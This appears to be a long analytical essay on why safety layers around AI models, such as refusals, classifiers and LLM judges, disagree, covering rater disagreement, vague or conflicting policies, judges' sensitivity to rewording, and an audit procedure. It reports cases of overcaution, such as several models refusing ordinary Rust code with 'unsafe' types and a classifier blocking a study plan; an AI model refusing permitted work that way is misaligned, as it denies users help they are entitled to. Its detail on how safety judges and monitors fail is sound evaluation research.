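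Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to identify the causes of disagreement from the ratings alone. They described each conversation by a list of plain facts, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". For each rater, they then fitted a short set of rules that predicts "unsafe" if any rule matches and "safe" otherwise. Comparing these rules with rules fitted to experts' labels shows where the rater and the experts differ. As a check, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. The rules are only approximate, and matched language models' labels 71% to 83% of the time.

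Applying the method to DICES revealed three patterns. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and others objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues describe the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the policy.

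The first pattern may also come from unclear instructions. The interface highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content. A rater who read that literally would also judge the user's messages, which is the same mistake as confusing a request flag with an output flag. Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as ratings from all 123 people, which seems to include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Some of the fitted rules may therefore describe careless raters.

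Missing labels can also be mistaken for disagreement. In a set of texts labelled for emotion, one annotator assigned a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 items. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the dataset's apparent disagreement to these blanks. The pattern is visible only if the dataset records who gave each label, and many published datasets drop that column.

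### Repeat ratings, expert panels and written reasons

Asking the same person again after a few months separates noise from settled opinion, because careless raters will often contradict their earlier answers and people with firm views should repeat them. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had six annotators re-rate some of their images after five months. Their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) also found that people agreed with themselves more than with one another in nearly all its datasets. The exception was a set of emojis with many low-quality Spanish annotations, where the pattern was reversed.

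An annotator may change a verdict for reasons other than carelessness. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments, label each segment's function, and repeat the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, and the changes followed a pattern. One reader and three texts are too few to generalise from, but a biologist who has thought about a borderline request for longer may likewise change her mind for good reasons. Repeat ratings also can't show whether annotators disagree because the instructions are unclear or because their values differ, since someone who misreads a rule may misread it the same way twice.

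Expert panels help rule out ignorance as the cause of disagreement. If laypeople split on a question about vaccines and virologists don't, the laypeople probably lacked knowledge. If the virologists also split, more expertise won't settle the question. For example, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses about mental health were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes this to different professional frameworks and norms, not to demographics.

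Written reasons can show which of two raters misread the text. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate logically and explained every label. They later reviewed their own explanations and one another's. Alpha was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after annotators withdrew labels they no longer stood by, and 0.69 after labels rejected by their peers were removed. The rise to 0.50 is good evidence that some of the original disagreement came from errors. The further rise is harder to interpret, because removing labels that others reject would increase agreement even if every label were defensible.

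Oesterling and colleagues also warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may make up a justification afterwards. The reasons raters give are most useful for finding factual mistakes, such as when a rater mistook a vaccine strain for the dangerous one. They are weaker evidence of what a rater values.

### What a majority vote discards

Majority voting gives the same label to a request that 51% of raters would flag and one that all of them would flag. It also hides which raters were outvoted. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had their own rules for flagging conversations that the overall majority considered safe. The majority labels contain no trace of those objections, so a model trained on them can't learn to predict them.

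When a panel is small, its label depends partly on which raters are chosen. If 40% of all possible raters would flag a request, a panel of five will label it unsafe by majority vote about 32% of the time. Some researchers avoid this problem by removing contested items. Zheng and colleagues kept a query only if at least five of six annotators agreed on the motive behind it, which made sense for a study that needed clear motives. But two safety layers tested only on such items would appear to agree more than they do on real traffic.

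Here is an invented set of 100 biology requests, with the share of a large panel that would flag each group and the scores of two classifiers that flag above 50%:

| Requests | Raters who would flag | Majority label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | Safe | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 40% | Safe | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 60% | Unsafe | 95% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | Unsafe | 95% | 95% |

The choice of standard decides which classifier is better:

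| Standard | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority label | 100% | 80% |
| Match with one randomly chosen rater | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Average squared gap between score and raters' share | 0.037 | 0.005 |

B makes 20 errors when judged against the majority label, and A makes none. But B is far closer to the distribution of ratings, because its scores reflect where people are divided and A's don't. A is the better choice if the developer only needs a block or a pass. B is more useful if requests that score near 50% can go to a reviewer. This evidence doesn't support reading either classifier's score as a probability of harm, since 40% of raters objecting to a request doesn't mean it has a 40% chance of ending in an attack.

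The middle row follows *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) in scoring a classifier against one rater at a time. B's 20 errors lower this score by only four points, because 40% of raters would have made the same call. The paper also proposes "rater equivalence", the number of human raters whose combined verdict would do as well as the classifier. In this example, a single rater matches another rater 79% of the time and a majority of three does so 82% of the time, so B's rater equivalence is between one and three.

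### When several labels are acceptable

A distribution of ratings still assumes that each rater has one answer, but a rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. When raters must choose one (forced choice), people or models that see the item the same way may still choose differently. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable.

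Suppose 40% of raters choose "unsafe" for the vaccine question, and 30% of those who choose "safe" would have accepted "unsafe" too. The share who find "unsafe" reasonable is then

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58

A developer might block any request for which at least half of raters accept "unsafe" as a reasonable label. That rule would block this request, even though most raters chose "safe" when they had to pick one label. An AI judge that answers "unsafe" in 40% of its runs but never accepts both labels would match the human forced choices exactly, yet applying the same rule to its answers would allow the request.

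In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues measured how much it matters that an item can have more than one acceptable rating when a developer picks an AI judge by its agreement with people. The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Models differed widely in how they chose between acceptable answers. On one task, rating whether text is fluent, judges that had answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in use than judges chosen with response sets, which record every answer a rater finds acceptable.

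That result depends partly on assumptions about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed how often people would accept a second label and repeated the analysis over a range of assumptions. They also assumed that all raters break ties on an item in the same way. The mechanism is hard to dispute, but these assumptions make the size of the loss uncertain.

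They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible, and otherwise asking for response sets. In their tests, when forced-choice labels already existed, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

Indeterminacy also affects the minimum number of errors a joint table implies. The 400 disagreements in the invented table imply at least 400 errors only if each of those requests has one correct verdict. If the policy allows either verdict on 100 of them, the minimum falls to 300.

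### Keeping the disagreement or settling it

Researchers disagree about what to do with split ratings. Those who want to keep them argue that an averaged label presents one group's view of harm as a fact. Rastogi and colleagues' bias images support this argument. Trained raters and two classifiers passed pictures that a more varied panel found harmful, and agreement among those raters and classifiers would not have revealed the problem. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), which studies people who label video with the help of AI suggestions, cautions that higher consistency may mean less random error or a loss of real differences between annotators.

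The argument for a single label is that a classifier has to either flag the vaccine question or let it through, and two researchers who ask the same thing should get the same treatment. On this view, if trained raters split, the rule is unfinished and whoever wrote it should finish it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, draws on a distinction by Röttger and colleagues that allows for this view. A single label is appropriate under prescriptive guidelines, which require raters to apply one interpretation, but it defeats the purpose of descriptive guidelines, which ask for raters' own opinions. Most datasets in the survey end up with one label anyway: disagreements are handled by simple majority in 48, by extra annotators in 27, by meetings in eight and by discarding disputed items in nine.

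Better guidelines can't remove every disagreement, however. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. For example, raters will agree more once a policy specifies whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a user who claims the Earth is flat, but only because someone has already made that choice for them.

For layers that enforce a written policy, the prescriptive view fits better, and people trained on that policy should provide the labels. A public panel would be a poor standard for a rule about virus cultures, for example. The individual ratings are still worth keeping with the final label, because a cluster of split votes shows where the policy's writers still have a decision to make. Some benchmarks publish two answers for ambiguous cases, such as ASSEBench's strict and lenient labels. A developer can also report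 the layers' agreement separately for requests where raters were nearly unanimous and requests where they split.

### Human agreement is not a ceiling

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* hypothesized that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. But a classifier can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. On the invented biology requests, two random raters agree 79% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46, while Classifier A agrees with a random rater 84.5% of the time, because it always matches the majority label and individual raters sometimes don't. Two classifiers that both match the majority would agree on all 100 requests.

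A model can also learn one person's standard. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Experts usually agree on 82% to 88% of such recordings. The models exceeded that range on a dataset labelled by one team, since they only had to reproduce that team's habits. On another dataset, where the usual disagreement between experts should matter more, they approached the top of the range. Richie, Grover and Tsui reached the same conclusion from simulations in a 2022 paper, which *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites.

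Human agreement is a useful comparison if the reviewers had the same policy, text and mix of requests as the model and the classifier. Suppose two trained reviewers reach a kappa of 0.8 on a sample, while the model and the classifier reach 0.4. Ambiguous requests alone are unlikely to explain the lower kappa, because the reviewers faced the same ambiguity. If the model and the classifier instead reach 0.95, they may be applying the policy more consistently than people do, or they may have learned the same mistakes from shared training data.

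The published figures for human agreement are poor benchmarks for comparing a model's refusals with the safety classifiers around it. The alpha of 0.24 comes from conversations designed to provoke and from images chosen because people had disagreed about them. DICES mostly covers subjects such as race, politics and gender, with few conversations on medicine and none chosen to test dual-use biology. A developer who wants to know how often informed people would disagree about virus cultures needs to ask virologists to judge using the policy.

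## Disagreement caused by the written policy

Virologists who judge by the same policy may still disagree because a term is vague, a case is missing, or two rules conflict. Two layers may also disagree because the developer deliberately gave them different rules, in which case the policy doesn't need fixing.

### Four policy causes

A vague term lets two careful judges apply the same rule differently. The cybersecurity policy for Fable 5's classifiers blocks "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Suppose a user asks, "Does this login page have any security holes?" The classifier has to decide before anyone has looked for the holes, and guess what other models would find. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, even though the rule hasn't changed. Anthropic describes a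 similar effect in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every scanner detects that flaw.

The model and the classifier can disagree when the policy doesn't cover a case. Suppose a policy forbids giving instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and a user pastes in his own instructions and asks, "Which of these steps is wrong?" The policy doesn't mention corrections. One of the two systems may treat a correction as a new instruction and the other may treat it as proofreading, without either violating the policy.

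Two clear rules can also conflict. Anthropic's policy lists fixing known vulnerabilities as benign and developing exploits as something to block. A user might ask, "Write a test that proves my patch fixes this bug." A good test has to trigger the bug in the unpatched program, so it may amount to a simple exploit. The model and the classifiers can disagree about this request until somebody decides which rule takes precedence.

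Some differences are deliberate, as in Fable 5.1. Its classifiers let any user search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in a compiled program, so whether they allow "Find the memory errors in this program" depends on which file the user attaches. Logan Kelly, in a post on the website of the vendor Waxell, lists scanning compiled programs among the tasks that go to Opus models instead. A plausible reason for the distinction is that developers have their own source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program.

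The model itself doesn't appear to have this restriction. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials with its safeguards off. Suppose users send 100 requests with source code and 100 with compiled programs. If the model answers them all and the classifier flags only those with compiled programs, raw agreement is 50% and kappa is 0, even though both layers worked as the developer intended.

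Layers can also have different rules because a developer uses an off-the-shelf classifier. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 real policies from eight fields and generated examples that broke or followed them. They note that a category such as "privacy violation" means something different on social media than in a personnel department. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples, and IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) caught 90%. On examples based on the EU AI Act, the figures were 4% and 79%, so the two must have disagreed on at least three quarters of the unsafe ones. The much larger gap on the EU AI Act examples suggests that the two classifiers learned different rules, although Llama Guard may just be worse at recognising such cases.

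Where the policy is vague, omits a case or contradicts itself, whoever labels the training examples usually has to choose a reading. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites work by Buyl and colleagues on how much discretion this gives annotators and training algorithms. If different people label the examples for the model and for the classifier, the two can learn different answers to a question that the policy's writers never considered.

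### Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning

A developer may also state the same rules differently when training the model and when prompting the classifier. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested how much the wording alone matters. Each judge read a six-point policy on matters such as fraud, illegal activity and sharing data without permission. It also read a trajectory, the record of what an AI agent received and did, and answered "safe" or "unsafe".

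One sample clause reads, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The study rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning. It restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms, and moved exceptions to the front. Two other rewrites changed the meaning slightly. One softened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour.

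A language model that was not among the judges wrote the rewrites, and three people compared them with the original on six points: the force of words such as "must", the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict in doubtful cases, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

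This is a strict test, but the synonym version of the sample clause may change its meaning. It prohibits "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". Consent usually comes from the person concerned, whereas an employer can give authorization, so a careful judge might have a reason to treat the two clauses differently. It is also unclear why Weng and colleagues describe 500 annotated pairs, since three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 trajectories would make 1,500.

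The 500 trajectories came from two benchmarks, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. The study used a part of ASSEBench in which each of 1,476 trajectories has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called the roughly 10% of trajectories whose labels differ ambiguous and the others clear, and drew 150 of each. "Ambiguous" means that the verdict depends on the standard, which isn't quite the same as people disagreeing under one standard. If a model refuses an ambiguous trajectory and a classifier passes it, each may match one of the two labels.

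The main judges were four inexpensive models of the kind developers use for automated checks. GPT-5.4 mini judged all 500 trajectories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 gave usable results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model added later, judged 200 trajectories.

The study's main measure subtracts rerun noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun

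Weng and colleagues measured the noise by giving each judge the same prompt three times and counting how often two runs differed. If a rewrite changes 14 of 200 verdicts (7%) and reruns differ 5% of the time, the excess over noise is 2 percentage points.

The subtraction may make noisy judges look less sensitive to wording than they are. Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict of the three reruns as the reference for each trajectory. If a judge answers "unsafe" 90% of the time, whatever the wording, two of its runs differ 18% of the time, but a new run differs from the majority of three only about 12% of the time. If the study counted flips against the majority, this judge's excess would be −6 points instead of zero, and the same error would hide a real effect of 6 points.

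The table shows the rerun noise, the excess flips for the equivalent rewrites, and the share of verdicts that changed when a strict policy replaced a lenient one or the reverse:

| Judge | Rerun noise | Restructured sentences | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three rewrites | Strict versus lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
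| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues report that the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite was 9.1% (95% interval 3.2% to 14.6%), for DeepSeek when exceptions were moved. Their results also include a larger effect, 10.4% for Gemini when sentences were restructured. In data they collected later, the Gemini effect fell to about 2%, while the DeepSeek effect stayed above 9%. The providers may have updated the models in between, but the DeepSeek effect is the more dependable finding because it appeared in both sets of data.

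Adding an irrelevant version number and log entry to the policy also flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe", though these figures include random changes between reruns.

### Real changes in the rules

The strict policy used phrases such as "no exceptions" and required an "unsafe" verdict when the judge was in doubt. The lenient one covered the same six subjects but required clear and significant harm, and favoured "safe" in borderline cases. For the four main judges, moving from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts. Of the 398 flips, 397 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's wording.

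A judge can change its labels in the right direction when the policy changes and still change too many of them. The judges also changed their labels on 30% to 68% of the clear trajectories, which people had labeled the same way under both standards, so each change meant contradicting the human label at least once. This may be partly because the study's two policies were further apart than the standards the human annotators used.

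The table doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react to real and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Replacing the strict policy flipped 70.5% of DeepSeek's verdicts, compared with an excess of 3.5% for the average equivalent rewrite, but that replacement altered every rule at once. A judge should react more to a weaker prohibition than to a rearranged sentence, yet softening "must not" to "should avoid" had less effect on all four main judges than moving an exception. This comparison supports their claim better, even though the differences are within the margin of error for most of the judges and the annotators thought that 30% of the rewrites meant to change the meaning hadn't changed it.

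### Flips on clear cases

Across the four judges, 18% to 43% of flips occurred on clear trajectories after an equivalent rewrite of the policy. Weng and colleagues call these flips unreasonable because neither the case nor the policy justified them. They treat the range as an upper bound, since moving an exception to the front may draw more attention to it. Without the rewrites that moved an exception, the range is 15% to 34%.

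These percentages are shares of flips rather than verdicts, and they depend on the mix of trajectories and rewrites in the sample. Two thirds of DeepSeek's ASSEBench trajectories were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If its flips had been randomly distributed, about 40% would have been "unreasonable", close to the observed 43%. The excess flip rate on clear trajectories is better evidence. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.3% for Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant.

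The difference between the two measures matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol. It showed no excess flips, and all 118 of its flips between the strict and lenient policies went in the expected direction. Yet 31% of its flips on the rewrites were on clear trajectories with equivalent wording. Since it flipped no more often after a rewrite than on a rerun, noise alone could account for that 31%. The study nevertheless rates this judge "fragile" with a score of 0.54 out of 1, using a formula that combines three parts:

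score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × share of flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips on clear cases)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first two parts of the deduction are zero because the formula ignores a negative excess, so the whole deduction comes from the share of flips on clear cases. It is fairer to say that this frontier judge handled equivalent wording well but was noisy.

The judges mostly flipped on different trajectories. For any two of the main judges, fewer than 20% of the trajectories that flipped for at least one flipped for both. Rewording a shared policy can therefore create or remove disagreements between two layers, even if the rules stay the same. The flip rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic, because three quarters of the ASSEBench sample was unsafe. But an excess of even 0.5% would affect 500 of 100,000 requests, about as many as the 550 on which either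 layer objected in the invented table.

The results also depend on the policy. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy on 150 trajectories. GPT-5.4 mini, which had been the steadiest of the four main judges, became the most sensitive to wording, with an excess of 6.1%. Both policies were short, so a developer whose policy has hundreds of clauses would have to repeat the test on that policy.

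### Stress-testing a specification

The policy for a model's behaviour, which developers call a specification or spec, is usually broader than a classifier's rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for weak points in specs by looking for requests that models respond to differently.

Zhang and colleagues started from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". For each of 150,000 random pairs of these values, they had three models write a request that made it hard to satisfy both. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote variants in which the user already favoured one of the values. After removing failed attempts,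 the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then placed each model's answer on that scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' positions on whichever of the two values divides them more. If five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 0 on a value, the standard deviation is about 2.6, well above the study's cut-off of 1.5 for high disagreement.

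To connect divergence with faults in a spec, the study checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each answer. An answer failed if the majority found that it broke the spec or couldn't tell whether it did.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
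| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on the last column. If the answers differ widely and the spec is sound, at least one should be acceptable. When all fail, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. For example, the spec requires models to assume good intentions but also to avoid helping with harm. When a risky request might be for research, a model can break the second rule by answering and the first by refusing.

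Among the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models, the share that all five failed rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. The scenarios that divide the models most are therefore a much better place to start looking for faults in the spec, though at least one model passed in about nine out of ten of them. Difficult subjects could also produce both more disagreement and more failures without any fault in the rules. The study relies on reading examples, rather than on statistics, to separate these explanations.

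In 17.9% of the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models, all five were judged to comply with the spec. For example, when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The spec allowed both responses. This is a gap in the spec only if OpenAI wanted it to settle which response the models should give.

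The three graders agreed only moderately. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of graders gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Rare labels can't explain the low kappa, because the graders marked between 36% and 48% of answers as problems. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the most, so part of the disagreement may come from its lower threshold for marking an answer as a problem.

The examples also show different readings of the same rules. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 found no false statement in it and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science conflicted with factual accuracy. The graders disagreed about whether a rule on accuracy covers omissions. On a question about how banks assess loans, o3 was stricter. It called for a disclaimer about financial advice,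 while Claude accepted the answer as educational. Neither grader was stricter in both cases, so the disagreements are hard to explain by different thresholds alone.

### Borrowing from legal interpretation

Courts have long had to apply vague and conflicting rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts two of the legal system's remedies to AI. One is a set of prompts based on canons, the conventions judges use to interpret statutes. The other is an automated process that repeatedly rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous, much as an agency issues regulations or a legislature amends a law. The paper reports that both show initial promise.

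Under a familiar canon of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those listed. If a policy bans "ransomware, spyware and other harmful programs", two layers that follow this canon should both allow a program that only shows annoying adverts. Another canon can settle a conflict between a specific rule and a general one by giving the specific rule priority. Canons are less useful when the policy omits a case, because there may be no relevant words to interpret.

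Canons make verdicts more consistent, but they don't guarantee that the verdicts match what the policy's writers wanted. If the writers meant to ban intrusive adverts, both layers would now agree on the wrong verdict. Rewriting the rule is safer in this respect, as long as the writers approve the new version themselves rather than leaving approval to the model that proposed it.

### Bad rules with high agreement, clear rules with low agreement

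A developer who looks only for disagreement will never find a bad rule that is clear enough to apply consistently. If a policy flagged every request that names a virus, the model and a classifier could apply it with a kappa of 1 and both block a parent's question about flu. The rule behind Fable 5's launch, which deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, was also fairly easy to apply consistently.

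Zhang and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the researchers consider this agreement a failure. Under OpenAI's spec, models were supposed to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and the spec included a similar example, about a tobacco company, in which the model should help. The models presumably gave more weight to factual accuracy. Some readers will think the refusals were right and the spec was wrong, but either way the problem produced no disagreement among the models.

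Some disagreements have causes other than the written policy. In one scenario, a user asked for code with "unsafe" types in Rust, an ordinary technical term in that language. Several larger models refused, while smaller ones helped. No reasonable cybersecurity rule covers that request, so the models that refused were mistaken. In another scenario, a user wanted a study plan for synthetic biology. Claude 4 Sonnet answered, but the classifier around Claude 4 Opus blocked the request. That difference came from the safeguards, although the study compares models.

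Weng and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek's judgment changed when the policy was reworded, although the rules stayed the same. An agent had rewritten and posted a public health article, and both human labels were "safe". With the original policy, DeepSeek also called this safe in all three runs. It called the same conduct unsafe, citing copyright, both when synonyms were substituted in the policy and when an exception was moved.

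The direction of a disagreement is also a clue to its cause. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety classifiers for models that read images, checked its main judge against human labels and found a kappa of 0.79 for refusals and 0.68 for harm. A second judge that scored the same responses was uniformly more lenient, yet it ranked the study's main conditions in the same order for all five classifiers. As with the two judges in Zhou and colleagues' pilot, a one-way difference suggests that the judges apply different thresholds. The written policy could still be the cause, because if a rule bans "detailed" instructions without defining the word, one judge can be consistently more lenient than another and still follow the rule.

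## Telling the causes of disagreement apart

When one judge is consistently stricter than another, the cause may be its threshold or an undefined word in its policy, and the verdicts look the same either way. To find out which, a developer has to change one thing at a time and see which disagreements disappear. A full audit has six steps:

1. Rerun each judge on the same input.
2. Check the coding of the verdicts by hand.
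3. Match the judges' thresholds, using held-out data.
4. Give both judges the same policy.
5. Clarify the disputed clause and test again.
6. Put what remains to a panel of experts who record their reasons.

Reruns and coding checks come first because noise and coding errors can look like any other cause. If a judge's verdict changes from run to run, it may also change by chance after a policy rewrite, and the developer would wrongly credit the rewrite. *MAWILE* (2026) describes an auditing tool for LLM judges that likewise runs each item several times to establish a baseline verdict before changing anything. Thresholds come before policies because a developer can test them on stored scores, while a new policy requires new verdicts. Experts come last because their time costs the most.

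| Cause | What should remove the disagreement | What else could explain that result |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun noise | Comparing majority verdicts over several runs | The request lies close to a judge's threshold |
| Coding error | Reading the reply and recoding it | The definition of a partial refusal is unclear |
| Different thresholds | Making both judges object equally often | One policy covers milder cases than the other |
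| Different policies | Giving both judges the same text | A judge reacted to the new wording, not the new rules |
| Unclear clause | Clarifying the clause | The new text changed the rule |
| Legitimate ambiguity | Nothing, and experts divide | The experts lacked information |
| One judge's mistake | Nothing, and experts agree | The judge ignored the policy it was given |

### Reruns and coding

In the invented table of 100,000 requests, the model alone refused 250 and the classifier alone flagged 150. Suppose the developer runs the model and the classifier five times each on these 400 requests, and their majority results agree on 40.

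The 400 requests are on the list because the verdicts differed on one run, so rerunning them can only take requests off it. A second run of all 100,000 would probably produce about 400 disagreements again, some of them new, so the shorter list doesn't mean that disagreement has fallen by 10%.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge decided three times whether each response met a criterion, and all three verdicts matched in 96.19% of cases. Weng and colleagues found that increasing their reruns from three to six changed the estimated noise by at most 0.4 percentage points. Three runs may therefore be enough to estimate a judge's overall noise, but more runs give a better estimate for a single request.

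A bad judge can also pass this step perfectly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score in both runs. That gives a reliability coefficient of 1.000, however good or bad the judge is.

Next, someone reads the remaining 360 cases and finds 60 coding errors. In 45 of them, the refusal detector labeled a warning or a statement like "I can't process audio" as a refusal. In the other 15, it labeled a partial refusal as a full answer. The person checking needs to see the request as well as the reply. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the reply, and three versions of the judge's prompt produced the same label for 75.1% of about 2.5 million replies. Agreement was generally lower on refusals and safe redirections than on compliance, and they think the missing request is probably the reason.

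Replies that the software can't read also belong in this step. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with several versions of the prompt. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before they reached an answer, so Messing excluded it. Scoring the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%, making the models look extremely sensitive to wording.

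### Matched thresholds

The remaining 300 disagreements are 180 requests that only the model refused and 120 that only the classifier flagged. Suppose the classifier is stricter than the model on biology and more lenient on cybersecurity, so each field needs its own threshold. The developer chooses the thresholds on a separate set of requests, so that the classifier flags as often as the model refuses in each field. It doesn't use the 300 disputed requests for this, because some combination of thresholds would remove many of those disagreements by luck.

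Here is the result when the developer applies the new thresholds to the original traffic:

| | Only the model refuses | Only the classifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, before | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Cybersecurity, after | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Biology, before | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Biology, after | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Lowering the cybersecurity threshold adds 120 flags, 90 of them on requests that the model refused, which resolves those disagreements, and 30 on requests that it answered, which creates new ones. Raising the biology threshold removes 60 flags, 50 from requests that the model answered and ten from requests that it refused. Together, the two changes resolve 140 disagreements and create 40.

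The audit continues with the 160 remaining old disagreements. The 40 new ones go on a separate list because they are a side effect of retuning. They also show that the judges rank some requests differently, since matching would leave no disagreements if only the thresholds differed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise shows mathematically that correcting a judge's scores overall doesn't necessarily remove its offsets on particular prompts.

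### A shared policy and a clearer clause

The developer now gives both judges the same policy, and 55 of the 160 disagreements disappear. The policy can go into the model's system prompt. Changing a classifier's policy is harder, because many classifiers have learned one fixed set of categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the Llama Guard family as an example. With such a classifier, the developer has to train a copy on the shared policy or use an LLM grader instead.

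Some judges don't follow a new policy when given one. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe examples and deleted only the rules that each one broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict on 64% of the examples, and on 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, changed its verdict on only 36%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image classifiers. If two judges still disagree when given the same policy, the reason may only be that one of them did not apply it. Deleting the relevant rule is a good way to check.

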